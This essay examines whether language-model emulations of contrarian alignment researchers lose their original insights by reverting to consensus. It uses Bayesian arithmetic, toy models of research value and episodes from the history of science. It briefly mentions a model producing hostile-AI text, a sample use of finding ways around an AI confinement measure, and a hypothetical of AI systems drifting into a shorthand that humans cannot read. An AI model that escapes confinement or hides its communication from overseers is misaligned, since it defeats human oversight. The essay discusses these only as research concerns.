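# Emulating contrarian researchers: what is lost when the emulation reverts to consensus

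## What does it mean for an emulated researcher to revert to consensus?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and keep doing it as the systems become more capable. Many people in the field fear that it moves too slowly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that the most advanced models already help build their successors, and examines whether models could help alignment researchers in the same way. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still named human researcher time as the bottleneck in fixing common failures such as deception. The paper's automated researchers are ordinary language models, which are programs that learn to predict text, and they don't imitate any particular person. A language model used this way, without data about one person, is a *generic model*.

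A different plan is to copy the researchers themselves. Someone would use a person's writings, interviews or records to prompt or train a language model to answer and work roughly as that person would, then run many copies of it. Such a model is an *emulation*, and the person it imitates is its *original*.

The *consensus* on a question is the most common answer or approach in the field. A *deviation* is the difference between one person's answer and the consensus. A *heterodox* or *contrarian* researcher has large, lasting deviations on questions central to the field. *Reversion* occurs when an emulation gives the consensus where the researcher it emulates would have deviated.

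### The proposals

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth on the Alignment Forum, opened an essay with the question "What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers". He files the idea under "Dumb Alignment Ideas" and calls it easily the best of them. The copies would do no worse than the researchers would have done themselves, and they could work faster than real time. Imitation is also a simple training objective. A system that really imitates people has aims about as safe as theirs, and Wentworth assumes for the sake of argument that training can produce such a system.

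Wentworth's doubts begin with the difference between simulating a researcher and predicting the researcher's text. The ideal simulation is a mind upload, which would run the researcher's own mind for a long time in a stable environment suited to research. People usually have in mind prompting a language model for, say, a johnswentworth post from the year 2050. The model only has to produce likely text, not do the decades of thinking that the upload would do before writing the post, and all of its training text predates that thinking. People request future research to see results nobody has yet, so the model must generalize far beyond existing writing. The one exception Wentworth allows is that he may become one of those old researchers who repeat themselves for decades, in which case the prediction would be easy but useless.

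Most of the essay is about the opposite error, too much generalization. A model that extrapolates too well might conclude that AI will have taken over by 2050, and so return what a hostile AI would write under Wentworth's name. It is unknown how much room there is between too little generalization and too much, and Wentworth advises asking only for work dated slightly in the future. A reader of the essay proposed shortening the leap further by having the emulated researcher wake up on the same day repeatedly, with a written record of all earlier work, while the system occasionally checks its predictions with the real person. Reversion to consensus is a case of too little generalization, where the output is harmless and familiar.

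In March 2023, a user called RomanS posted a more hands-on version, *Project “MIRI as a Service”*, on LessWrong, a forum with many readers in the alignment field. The title refers to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field. RomanS would ideally upload the institute's staff with their consent, make thousands of copies and speed them up by orders of magnitude. As a fallback, RomanS proposes collecting everything a person ever wrote, training the best available language model on it, and repeating this whenever a better model comes out. The post's sample uses include finding ways around a confinement measure, criticising a research roadmap and summarising a paper for a reporter.

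It also offers a starter prompt, which tells the model to be the world's top alignment expert, to agree with Eliezer Yudkowsky (the institute's founder) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that misaligned AI is a global risk, and to know a list of research topics. This describes a well-read member of the field with two or three stated opinions. It doesn't change how the model answers any other question. A reader suggested comparing the emulation's answers with the researcher's own, which is still the obvious test.

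A 2025 LessWrong post asked why nobody was emulating researchers yet. It argued that a top model, given a person's writings and a clever prompt, starts to think like that person, and it imagined hundreds of virtual alignment researchers, including a digital Yudkowsky that runs millions of tests on each new model. One reader, who often asks models to comment on drafts in Yudkowsky's voice, replied that the answers lack the "extreme unique insight" of the real Yudkowsky. The reader thought that a thousand pages of his unedited stream of thought, which only he could supply, might improve the answers considerably.

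### Three ways to build an emulation

The quickest way to emulate a researcher is with a long prompt. In *Sideloading*, Turchin and Sitelew (2024) give the model a book-sized list of facts about a person and revise the list as the person comments on the results. The model stays the same and receives the list before every answer.

Fine-tuning changes the model by continuing its training on the person's texts until it predicts them well. In *Virtual Comments*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern suggests training one model on every LessWrong article and comment, so that an author could enter a draft and get a comment from each of several simulated users. Where that is impractical, a long prompt could hold the same material.

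Interviews are meant to capture what the person never wrote down. No one seems to have emulated a researcher this way yet, but *Guardian Angels*, a 2026 proposal on Gwern's site for models that take on one user's values and preferences, combines continued training with elicitation, in which the system asks the user questions and learns from the answers. Interviews could improve an emulation a lot, though they cover only the questions somebody thought to ask.

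Any of these methods reproduces a person's manner well. *Recreation of EA pioneer Igor Kiriluk* describes an emulation of a real person from the effective altruism movement, and a friend found that it conveyed his style, slang and interests with high accuracy. In *Writing For The AIs*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger says he hates imitations of his style, which capture all the quirks and land in an "uncanny valley". Both reports concern traits that appear on nearly every page a person writes, unlike an opinion on a new problem, which the person hasn't written down.

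### One researcher, three questions

Holm, an invented researcher, has argued for ten years that AI systems trained on human approval learn to look good to whoever rates them, and that labs should stop using approval as a training signal. Most of her colleagues think better raters will fix the faults in approval training.

Someone asks the emulation of Holm whether labs should keep training models on human ratings, a question she has written a dozen essays about. The emulation says no and gives Holm's reasons.

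Holm never wrote about whether labs should use ratings from a second AI instead. Her argument carries over, since a model can learn to fool a machine rater too. But she might think a machine rater escapes the objection because its builders can inspect it. Her essays suggest that labs shouldn't use these ratings, though they don't settle the matter.

Then suppose two labs find that their models, when they work together, drift into a shorthand that no human can read. Holm never considered this problem, and the emulation is asked what the field should study first. Her colleagues would recommend building a translator. The real Holm might spend a month on the problem, talk to a linguist, and decide that the shorthand is harmless and that the messages still in plain English are the ones to worry about. Nobody could have predicted that from her essays, and she could not have predicted it herself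 before the month began. Like her colleagues, the emulation recommends a translator, though it writes in Holm's style and includes a gibe at human raters.

The reason lies in what a prompt does. As johnswentworth puts it, prompting amounts to Bayesian conditioning on the distribution of text that the model has learned. For a question *q*, a possible answer *a* and personal data *D*, this means

P(*a* | *q*, *D*) ∝ P(*a* | *q*) × P(*D* | *a*, *q*).

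The first factor on the right is the probability the generic model gives the answer without any data about the person. The second is how well the personal data fit someone who would give that answer. If the data fit every answer equally well, the second factor is the same for all of them, so the result is just the generic model's prediction.

Some made-up numbers show how strongly the data must favor Holm's answer. Suppose the generic model gives the consensus 70 percent on each question, a familiar minority view 25 percent and Holm's own answer 5 percent. Suppose also that her essays fit a person who holds her answer better than a person who holds either of the others, by the factor in the second column.

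| Question | How much better the essays fit Holm's answer | Emulation gives Holm's answer | Emulation gives the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 100 times | 84% | 12% |
| Ratings from an AI | 10 times | 34% | 48% |
| Private shorthand | no better | 5% | 70% |

In the middle row, the essays favour Holm's answer ten to one, but an emulation that returns its single most likely answer still returns the consensus. To become more than 50 percent likely, an answer that starts at 5 percent needs data that favour it by more than 19 to 1, and an answer that starts at 1 percent needs more than 99 to 1. An emulation of a researcher who shares the consensus is right 70 percent of the time with no personal data. So the further a researcher's views are from the field's, the more evidence an emulation needs on each question to reproduce them.

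Real models only approximate this arithmetic, and the further training that turns them into chatbots can make things worse. Gwern complains in *Virtual Comments* that feedback from chatbots tends to be flattering and obvious, and he wants to simulate particular people to break that habit. His example is modest, though. If even a language model can predict an obvious criticism that Yudkowsky would make of a draft, the author may as well deal with it before publishing.

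A small trial from November 2024 shows what can happen on a less predictable topic. Alexey Turchin, who posts as avturchin, published *If I care about measure, choices have additional burden*, a short argument about personal identity and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. He added replies that Claude Sonnet 3.5 had written in the voices of well-known LessWrong users. The imitation of Yudkowsky sighs, calls the whole framing confused, says he thought this was cleared up around 2008 and sends readers back to his old essays. The imitation of Wei Dai, a decision theorist, lists open problems and reports some progress on the mathematics. When a simulated colleague asks for his current thinking, he announces a "key insight" that identical copies might have different logical roles, but the sentence trails off in an ellipsis. This was one casual attempt with a model that is now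 two years old. A stronger model would surely finish the sentence, but it might not finish it as Wei Dai would.

### The argument in four steps

The complaint about missing insight can be put as an argument:

1. What a contrarian researcher adds to a field lies in their deviations from its consensus.
2. An emulation reproduces only what its data about the original determine.
3. On new problems, the data leave the original's deviations undetermined.
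4. So on new problems the emulation returns what a generic model already gives.

A capable model can work out what follows from Holm's principles, as on the question about AI raters, and a better model can follow them further. Premise 2 still holds if "determine" covers everything a very good reader could infer from the data. But then the argument depends more on premise 3, and whether that premise is true depends on where deviations come from. If all of Holm's odd views follow from two or three principles she has often stated, a strong enough model could derive her view of the shorthand. If they come from taste, a chance talk with a linguist, or an experiment that fails next spring, her essays contain no trace of them. How often each case occurs has to be measured, and researchers have begun to measure how much of a person's difference from others an emulation keeps.

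The step to 4 also assumes that consensus fills whatever gap the data leave, but other things can fill it. An emulation may produce a *caricature*, relying on Holm's best-known trait and treating the shorthand as one more trick for fooling raters. This sounds heterodox, but it is not what she would think. An emulation may also make up evidence. Readers on LessWrong give high scores to comments that report first-hand experience, so a model asked for a high-scoring comment by Gwern might write that he has tried the idea a hundred times and it never worked, even if the idea is new and nobody has tried it. These outputs differ from the generic model's, but the difference doesn't come from the original. A more careful version of step 4 would be that on new problems the emulation returns nothing *of the original's* that a generic model lacks.

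None of this counts against using emulations on old problems. Holm's emulation could check every new training plan against her standing objection at any hour, and most of the sample uses in *Project “MIRI as a Service”* are of that kind. The 2025 post predicted no genius-level insights from a digital Yudkowsky that year, only routine work such as evaluating models. Such work may justify the effort in some cases, but it falls well short of solving the alignment problem.

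Premise 1 is a claim about how research fields work, while the other premises are about AI. It could be false of Holm. Perhaps her colleagues value her mainly because she is quick and careful at things they also do, and her unusual opinions are mostly wrong. If so, an emulation that lost those opinions would lose very little.

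## Where does a contrarian researcher's value come from?

When an emulation reverts to consensus, the field's loss depends on how much one researcher pursuing a different approach would add, compared with one more pursuing the approach everybody shares.

### A toy model

The numbers here are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose a field has one main approach to its problem, which will succeed with probability 0.30. Many people already work on it, so one more worker raises that chance by only 0.002. Holm works on something else, which has a 0.05 chance of success whether or not the main approach fails. Her work makes a difference only if the main approach does fail, which happens with probability 0.70. So she raises the chance that the field solves its problem by

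0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035.

This is over seventeen times what she would add on the main approach, even though her own approach fails nineteen times out of twenty.

Now suppose an emulation of Holm takes her approach with probability 0.1 and otherwise joins the main one. Its expected contribution is

0.1 × 0.035 + 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.0053,

or about 15 percent of hers. Even that is generous, because a generic model working on the main approach would add 0.002 without any data about Holm. Above that baseline Holm adds 0.033 and the emulation adds 0.0033, exactly a tenth. In this model, an emulation's advantage over a generic model shrinks in step with *retention*, the share of the original's deviations that it reproduces.

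Heterodoxy doesn't always pay. An independent approach with success probability *p* adds 0.70 × *p*, which beats joining the main approach only if

*p* > 0.002 / 0.70 ≈ 0.003.

That is about 0.3 percent, or one chance in 350. This is a low threshold, but plenty of crank theories would fall below it, and nobody can directly measure whether Holm's approach has a 5 percent or a 0.1 percent chance. At 0.1 percent she adds 0.0007, and an emulation that reverted would do the field more good than she does. The threshold is higher in a small field. If one more worker on the main approach added 0.02, a heterodox approach would need a chance of almost 3 percent.

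The independence assumption matters too. If both approaches rely on researchers being able to inspect what an AI system is doing, they may well fail together. Holm's value depends on the chance that her approach works *given that the main one has failed*. If that chance is 0.01, she adds 0.007, three and a half times what a worker on the main approach adds.

A contrarian's contribution also shrinks if somebody else would have taken up her idea anyway. In *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a question posted in 2024, Wentworth argued that a discovery has little impact if someone else would soon have made it. He advised researchers who want to make a difference to study discoveries that nobody else was close to, and tentatively offered Claude Shannon's information theory as one. One commenter doubted that anyone can identify such cases with confidence. Biologists neglected Mendel's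 laws of heredity for decades before several rediscovered them, so Mendel may have changed little. The commenter also noted that speed has value. If important discoveries must come in a fixed order, making one a year early brings all the later ones forward by a year.

In the toy model, a 50 percent chance that someone else would do Holm's work halves her contribution to 0.0175, which is still almost nine times 0.002.

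### Reversion that more runs can cure

An emulation could follow Holm a tenth of the time in two ways. Under *random reversion*, its output varies between runs, so on any question about one run in ten takes her approach. Under *systematic reversion*, it always follows her on the same tenth of the questions and never on the others. A test that runs the emulation once per question gives 10 percent in both cases, so distinguishing them requires repeated runs on the same question.

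| Runs per question | Her approach appears at least once, random reversion | Her approach appears at least once, systematic reversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% of questions | 10% of questions |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 10% |

So running the emulation a hundred times almost completely solves the problem of random reversion, provided that someone can recognise the good output, but it doesn't help with systematic reversion.

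*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of this distinction. If *q* is the chance that one run produces something useful, then *k* independent runs all miss with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*. This probability approaches zero as *k* grows, unless *q* is zero, in which case every run misses. The paper calls the share of such cases the "blind-spot floor". On 500 software repair tasks, a small OpenAI model solved 67.0 percent in a single run. Eight runs included at least one correct repair on 79.0 percent of the tasks, and sixteen runs on 79.2 percent. This near-plateau doesn't prove that *q* is exactly zero on the remaining tasks, but one success in a million runs would be about as bad for anyone with a limited budget.

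An average can hide how much of the failure is systematic. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that an older open model, Llama-3-8B, solves problems from a mathematics benchmark 27 percent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer on 96 percent of them. The real figure is 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. A second model from another company tended to fail on the same problems. Mathematics answers are either right or wrong, unlike much of what an emulation produces, but average retention alone is likewise not enough to work out what a hundred runs of an emulation would give.

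Reversion in an emulation is probably a mixture. The emulation in the earlier example gave Holm's answer to the question about the private shorthand 5 percent of the time, so a hundred runs would almost certainly include it. But the generic model would give it just as often, so Holm's essays would have contributed nothing. An answer that took her a month of work and a talk with a linguist probably starts far below 5 percent. If it starts at one in 10,000, a hundred runs have about a 1 percent chance of finding it.

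Language models may also vary less from run to run than people hope. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) covers more than 70 models and reports that a model repeats itself on open-ended questions even at settings chosen to strongly encourage variety. Different models also gave strikingly similar answers. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the results fell into two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) repeats the metaphor test on newer models without finding two tight clusters, and criticizes the original study for having no human answers for comparison. However, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separately tests 38 models and finds that each model's repeated answers stay close together. The sameness looks real, but it isn't clear that a model repeats itself more than a group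 of specialists would.

Someone then has to pick out the good output. Under random reversion, a hundred runs produce about ninety versions of the consensus and ten of Holm's approach. A majority vote, a common way to choose among a model's answers, would discard hers. Even in mathematics, Iyengar found that the accuracy of voting levelled off near 43 percent, although the samples included a correct answer for 98 percent of the problems. Using other language models as judges helps less than it might, because they share mistakes. On another mathematics benchmark, a third of the wrong answers were marked correct by at least six of eight AI judges.

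Methods that force a model to vary its answers run into the same difficulty. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a tradeoff in which the pool contains more of the rare correct answers, but each sample is less accurate and a majority vote can do worse. Choosing the right answer from the pool also seems to get harder as the problems get harder. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), the selection method closed 29 percent of the gap between voting and perfect selection on one set of hard problems, but only 13 percent on a harder set.

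More information helps the judge. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues let the judging model look through the code it was meant to repair, it recovered 40 percent of the available gain instead of 24. Holm herself is the best-informed judge of proposals from an emulation of her. She could read a hundred short proposals in a day or two and mark the ones she would pursue, but this uses the researcher time that the emulation was supposed to save.

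### How accuracy can rise while value falls

Scoring emulations by how often they give the original's own answer can rank two of them in the wrong order. Say Holm agrees with the consensus on 90 questions out of 100 and deviates on ten. A cautious emulation gives the consensus answer every time and matches her on 90. A bolder one reproduces five of her ten deviations but also deviates on ten questions where she agrees with the consensus, so it matches her on only 85.

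If each question is a choice of approach with the toy model's payoffs, and invented deviations are worth nothing, the cautious emulation contributes 100 × 0.002 = 0.20 and the bolder one contributes 5 × 0.035 + 85 × 0.002 = 0.345. Tuning the bolder emulation to behave like the cautious one would raise its accuracy by five points but reduce its value by over 40 percent.

Survey research has the same problem. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared language models given a description of each respondent with a baseline that predicted the average of the other respondents' answers. The baseline was more accurate on all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100, even though it had no information about how any respondent differed from that average.

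Statisticians call a general version of this shrinkage. Someone who estimates many quantities from noisy data can reduce the total squared error by pulling every estimate toward a common centre, with the farthest estimates moving the most. *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, by Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, explains that the total error falls on average, but single estimates can get worse. Its example is the baseball player Roberto Clemente, who got a hit in 40 percent of his first 45 times at bat in a season. Shrinkage pulls the estimate of his ability toward 26.5 percent, the average of the 18 players in the data.

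Shrinking estimates toward the average can hide the exceptions a researcher is looking for. *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator* (Efron, 2023) describes a study of 6,033 genes whose researchers hoped to find a few that behave very differently in men with prostate cancer. For a gene with a measured difference of 4, the classic shrinkage formula gives an estimate of 0.901. A more flexible method gives 2.555 because it learns from the data that most genes show no difference while a few show a large one. Training on many researchers with large and lasting deviations might similarly help emulations preserve real exceptions, though an emulation would still need evidence about which deviations are Holm's.

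### Rare good ideas and the cost of finding them

In the toy model, a good idea adds value and a bad one subtracts nothing. Scott Alexander (2019) defends roughly this accounting in *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out*. He imagines a box that produces scientific hypotheses. Half are false, and the other half are as important as relativity. He thinks the box would be the most valuable object in the world, and guesses that it would still be so if only one hypothesis in a hundred were true. Even one in a thousand seems pretty good to him. Testing ideas is easier than having them. If Arthur Eddington hadn't tested relativity, another astronomer would have, but few people could have come up with the theory.

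Alexander thinks original people produce both great ideas and terrible ones, because a mind that notices patterns everyone else has missed will sometimes see patterns that aren't there. Isaac Newton worked out gravity and also spent much of his time looking for hidden codes in the Bible. Later physicists used his theory of gravity and ignored the codes. Alexander therefore recommends *positive selection*, in which one good original idea is enough to make a thinker worth reading, over *negative selection*, in which one terrible idea is enough to rule the thinker out. Someone who is never badly wrong but never surprising is less worth reading, and an emulation that has reverted to consensus fits that description.

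He acknowledges that an author's ninety-nine stupid ideas are a reason to suspect a hidden flaw in the hundredth, and that people who can't tell when an author is wrong should instead read someone who reliably reports the conventional view.

Much of the criticism in the comments on *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* is about the time and money it takes to discard bad ideas. One commenter objected to the suggestion that people only have to test the ideas a thinker produces. The Large Hadron Collider cost 7.5 billion euros, and the commenter had spent tens of hours checking a single scholar's work. If checking an idea takes 20 hours and one idea in a hundred is good, finding a good one takes 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. The commenter also pointed out that if half of a thinker's claims are obviously false, most of the rest are probably false in subtler ways. These subtler errors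 do more damage because people may go on believing them.

A large supply of ideas is also less useful when the reviewer who filters them makes mistakes. Suppose one idea in a hundred is good, and the reviewer accepts 90 percent of the good ideas and 10 percent of the bad ones. Then only about 8 percent of the accepted ideas are good. With a larger supply, the reviewer accepts more ideas, but the share of good ones stays the same.

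Another commenter had often used Alexander's argument to recommend an unreliable but inventive person, and regretted it. The commenter argued that research communities build on conclusions they don't re-examine every time, so they need some way to decide whom to trust. Some thinkers also manipulate people, and a listener who plans to ignore their bad arguments may not notice them in time. Alexander largely agreed but said he had been thinking of books, since people filter ideas less well when they meet a charismatic person. The commenter later preferred to share information about such people rather than warn others away from them.

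Two other readers suggested that a few people act as "angel investors", who would look closely at strange ideas, knowing that most will fail, and pass on the survivors to a wider audience. This would suit emulations fairly well, because a small group could read a lot of odd output so that the whole field wouldn't have to.

In 2024 a reader noted that engineers had begun to build something like Alexander's box. In FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, a language model proposes computer programs and an automatic evaluator throws out the ones that don't work. But this works only if a computer can score the ideas, and correct ideas aren't always valuable. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) proves, for a formal model of machines that generate mathematics, that a perfect check of correctness can leave a machine with no information about which true results are worth having. Alignment research often lacks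 even a check of correctness. For example, testing Holm's view that the shorthand is harmless might take months of experiments, and the next generation of models could still behave differently.

### Skill, taste and persistence

Alexander's geniuses have outrageous ideas, pursue them "obsessively despite naysayers", and are usually very good at their work. Their persistence and skill are a problem for the first premise of the argument about reversion, that a contrarian's contribution lies only in their deviations from consensus.

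The toy model can account for skill. Suppose Holm's approach has a 5 percent chance of working if she pursues it but only 1 percent if an average colleague does, and that she would add 0.010 on the main approach, compared with 0.002 for the average colleague.

| | With Holm's skill | With average skill |
|---|---|---|
| Holm's approach | 0.035 | 0.007 |
| Main approach | 0.010 | 0.002 |

An emulation with all of Holm's skill and none of her deviations would now keep 29 percent of her value, up from 6 percent without the skill. So the premise is too strong, since most of her contribution comes from combining skill with deviation.

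This helps the case for emulation less than it seems to, because an emulation's ability to write code or prove theorems comes almost entirely from the underlying language model, and the generic model has the same ability. If both add 0.010 on the main approach, the emulation that always reverts is again worth no more than the baseline. Skill would count in the emulation's favour only if it learned from Holm's writings to do something the generic model does badly.

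Taste is harder to separate from deviation. A researcher with good taste picks problems that turn out to matter and drops dull ones early. An emulation can learn Holm's taste from the consensus where she agrees with the field, but where she differs, her choice of problem is itself a deviation, and the emulation can revert to consensus on it. Researchers also tend to explain their conclusions at more length than their reasons for skipping a topic, so the data may contain little evidence of their taste.

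Persistence matters because a research project is a long series of decisions. Suppose an emulation starts on Holm's approach and has a 90 percent chance of staying with it at each of 20 decisions. The chance that it stays to the end is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. Holm has defended her view for ten years and doesn't reconsider it every day. A written plan could make the emulation somewhat steadier too, because it would need to depart from consensus only once and then follow the plan. It would still have to predict when Holm would have given up.

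### Deviations that follow from a few premises

An emulation might recover some of the deviations that matter, even on new problems. Many of Holm's unusual opinions follow from her objection to approval training. Varga, a second invented researcher, deviates just as often, but for reasons unrelated to each other. He distrusts one method because it once wasted a year of his time, likes another because of a conversation on a train, and has a private theory about a third. Knowing a hundred of his odd opinions wouldn't help anyone guess the next one.

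A simple formula shows the difference. Write a researcher's deviation on question *q* as

*d*(*q*) = *u*₁*v*₁(*q*) + … + *u*ₙ*v*ₙ(*q*) + *e*(*q*).

Each *u* is the distance between the researcher and the field on one basic premise, and the matching *v*(*q*) is how much the question depends on that premise. The last term, *e*(*q*), is whatever is peculiar to the question. A researcher's old writings can reveal the *u*'s, and a capable language model can work out the *v*'s for a new problem. If *e*(*q*) is unrelated to anything the researcher wrote earlier, even a perfect reader can't predict it, so retention on new problems can't go much above the share of the deviations that comes from the premises. This share might be large for Holm, but it is close to zero for Varga.

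Comments on LessWrong give some informal support to the idea that unusual views can come in connected sets. One commenter on Alexander's essay says that people with coherent philosophies, even opposed ones, think more like each other than like moderates who take unprincipled middle positions. Another, replying to Wentworth's question about discoveries, credits the ancient Epicureans with early versions of natural selection, inheritance from both parents and the equal fall of bodies in a vacuum. The commenter traces all of these to the simple method of keeping every possible explanation open, then looking for single explanations that cover several phenomena. The list contains only successes, though. The Epicureans also thought the sun was about as big as it looks, and a model that had learned their method would have trouble predicting their next conclusion.

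There is also a little measured evidence from ordinary survey respondents. Ahn and colleagues split the stable part of people's deviations into a general tendency to answer higher or lower than others and a part specific to particular questions. The question-specific part was about 8.5 times as large. Such views can still be predictable when they are connected with each other, as political opinions often are. On ten questions about which policies people supported, the language model's predictions recovered question-specific deviations worth 13.4 percent of the variance. On 29 other questions they recovered only 0.4 percent, although people's stable views varied about as much there.

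We would expect this pattern if policy views follow from a few broader attitudes that appear in a person's profile. The study can't show whether, on the other questions, the profiles lacked the relevant facts or the model failed to use them. Researchers who publish on a question for years have probably developed more consistent views than survey respondents have, so they may be easier to predict.

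If Holm's view of a new problem follows from one sentence about approval training, a user can give that sentence to a generic model and ask what follows, without needing the thousand pages of personal data. Her colleagues could also derive her view, but they reject the premise and seldom bother, so a machine that does it for them has some use. An emulation would add most where Holm relies on premises she has never spelled out. For example, she may trust a result less the more neatly it fits the theory of the person who found it, and may have acted on this in hundreds of reviews without ever stating it. A model given all of those reviews might pick up the habit before Holm noticed it herself.

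## Does the history of science show that dissenters drive progress?

The toy model depends on how often an unorthodox approach succeeds, and its 5 percent figure was invented. Defenders of contrarians usually point to history instead. Two of their best examples are continental drift and the bacterial cause of peptic ulcers (sores in the lining of the stomach or upper gut). Geologists took over fifty years to accept drift, and doctors took about ten to accept the bacterial cause of ulcers.

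### Continental drift, 1912 to 1968

Around the end of 1910, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener noticed in an atlas how well the coasts of South America and Africa fit together, as others had before him. He thought little of it until the next autumn, when he came across a survey of fossils that the two continents share. In January 1912 he told a meeting of geologists in Frankfurt that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. He published a book on the subject in 1915.

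Wegener's evidence for continental drift came from fossils, rocks and past climates. *Mesosaurus*, a small freshwater reptile, had lived in both southern Africa and Brazil and could hardly have swum the Atlantic. Rock formations that stopped at one coast continued on the other. Ancient glaciers had left scratches in India, and coal, which forms from swamp plants, lay under Arctic Spitsbergen. Most geologists explained the fossils with land bridges that had later sunk into the ocean. Wegener replied that continents are made of lighter rock than the ocean floor, so a land bridge would float too high to sink.

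Wegener had no good account of what moved the continents. He suggested a force from the Earth's rotation and the pull of the tides, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that both were far too small. Wegener also believed, from faulty longitude measurements, that Greenland was moving away from Europe by many metres a year, when the real figure is about two centimetres. One American critic repeated a colleague's complaint that accepting the theory would mean forgetting seventy years of geology and starting again. The historian Naomi Oreskes, in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), writes that American geologists also distrusted Wegener's method, because he seemed to have started from a grand theory and then looked for support.

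Wegener died in 1930. A few geologists continued to support his idea. Arthur Holmes proposed that slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust carry the continents, which is close to the modern view, and Alexander du Toit of South Africa spent years matching rocks on both sides of the Atlantic. But most geologists changed their minds because of data that nobody had in Wegener's lifetime. In the 1950s, the magnetism of old rocks indicated that continents had moved relative to one another. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews explained magnetic stripes on the sea floor as a record of new crust forming at mid-ocean ridges and spreading outward. Surveys soon found that the stripes on either side of a ridge mirror each other, and by about 1968 most specialists accepted that the continents move.

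It's hard to say how much Wegener sped this up. The people who mapped the sea floor might have worked it out without him, although already having his hypothesis must have helped.

### A bacterium in the stomach, 1979 to 1994

In June 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, saw curved bacteria in a biopsy from an inflamed stomach. Most doctors thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. They blamed ulcers on excess acid, often made worse by stress, and treated them with acid-reducing drugs. The ulcers healed but tended to come back when patients stopped taking the drugs.

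Doctors also had a specific reason to dismiss bacteria. Several researchers had reported spiral bacteria in human stomachs since the nineteenth century, but in 1954 Eddy Palmer, an American gastroenterologist, examined biopsies from more than a thousand patients and found none. He concluded that the earlier researchers had probably seen bacteria from the mouth or bacteria that had multiplied after death. His sample was large, and few people returned to the question for 25 years. Palmer missed the bacteria because his stain barely shows them. Warren used a silver stain that makes them stand out. The philosopher Kevin Zollman later used this case as the main example for his model of how a scientific community can settle on a wrong answer too early.

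Barry Marshall, a young doctor training at the same hospital, joined Warren in 1981. The next year they took biopsies from 100 patients and found the bacteria in 58 of them, including all 13 who had ulcers in the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. More than thirty attempts to grow the bacteria failed. The laboratory threw away its culture plates after two days, but then the staff left some in the incubator over the Easter holiday, and the bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, appeared.

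Australia's gastroenterological society rejected Marshall's proposed talk in 1983, but *The Lancet* published the full results in 1984. Critics fairly objected that the bacteria might move into tissue that something else had damaged, so Marshall drank a culture of them. Within about ten days he had vomited and developed an inflamed stomach. This was evidence that the bacterium could cause inflammation in a healthy person, but he never developed an ulcer. Stronger evidence came from trials in which far fewer ulcers returned after antibiotics cleared the infection. In 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients, and in 2005 Warren and Marshall received the Nobel Prize.

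John Lykoudis, a doctor in Greece, had treated ulcers this way before them, giving his patients antibiotics from 1958. He was roughly right and persisted for years, but he ran no controlled trial and had no organism to show his colleagues. The Greek authorities fined him, and his treatment had almost no effect on medicine elsewhere.

### Shared training and rival theories

Warren was a well-trained pathologist, which fits Thomas Kuhn's view of who overturns scientific traditions. In "The Essential Tension", a 1959 lecture to a conference on scientific talent, Kuhn objected to the popular picture of the creative scientist as someone free of received ideas. He argued that most research requires people who agree on what the problems are and what would count as a solution. Before Newton, students of light belonged to competing schools that kept arguing over the foundations, and they made little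 cumulative progress. Shared commitments let scientists work on small, difficult problems and give them expectations precise enough that they can notice when results don't match. Kuhn therefore thought that the people who overturn a tradition usually come from inside it, and that a good scientist has to live with a tension between accepting the tradition and being willing to break it.

Warren fits this account well because he had examined enough normal tissue to know that the bacteria didn't belong there. Wegener fits less well because he came from another science, though his argument about floating continents used geophysics that many of his opponents accepted. The account also has some systematic support from a 2020 study by Wuestman and colleagues, quoted by Larrègue and Gingras (2026) in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, which found that most breakthroughs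 answer an existing question and agree with the current literature.

Paul Feyerabend drew nearly the opposite lesson. In *Against Method* (1975) and several earlier papers, he argued that scientists should multiply theories that contradict the accepted one, even when it fits the known facts, because some of the evidence against a theory becomes visible only once a rival exists. His main example was Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. Botanists had described it in the 1820s, but nobody could have used it to refute the strict form of the second law of thermodynamics by measurement alone, because the heat and movement involved are too small to track. In 1905, Einstein used the rival theory that heat is the motion of molecules to predict how far the particles would drift, and Jean Perrin's experiments soon confirmed his prediction.

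If Feyerabend is right, a rival theory can be useful even when it is false, because it helps people decide where to look. A contrarian who turns out to be wrong therefore still has some value, as does an emulation that faithfully keeps the contrarian's theory. The argument is weaker for rivals that make no new predictions, and every test of a bad rival takes time from other work.

In *Social Empiricism* (2001), the philosopher Miriam Solomon judges dissent by looking at the whole scientific community rather than at individual scientists. She calls anything that influences a scientist's choice of theory a "decision vector", whether it is evidence or something like pride, friendship or familiarity. In her view, disagreement is healthy when each theory has some empirical success that the others lack, the community's effort roughly follows those successes, and the non-empirical influences are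 spread evenly enough to cancel out. She considers consensus appropriate only when one theory has all the empirical successes.

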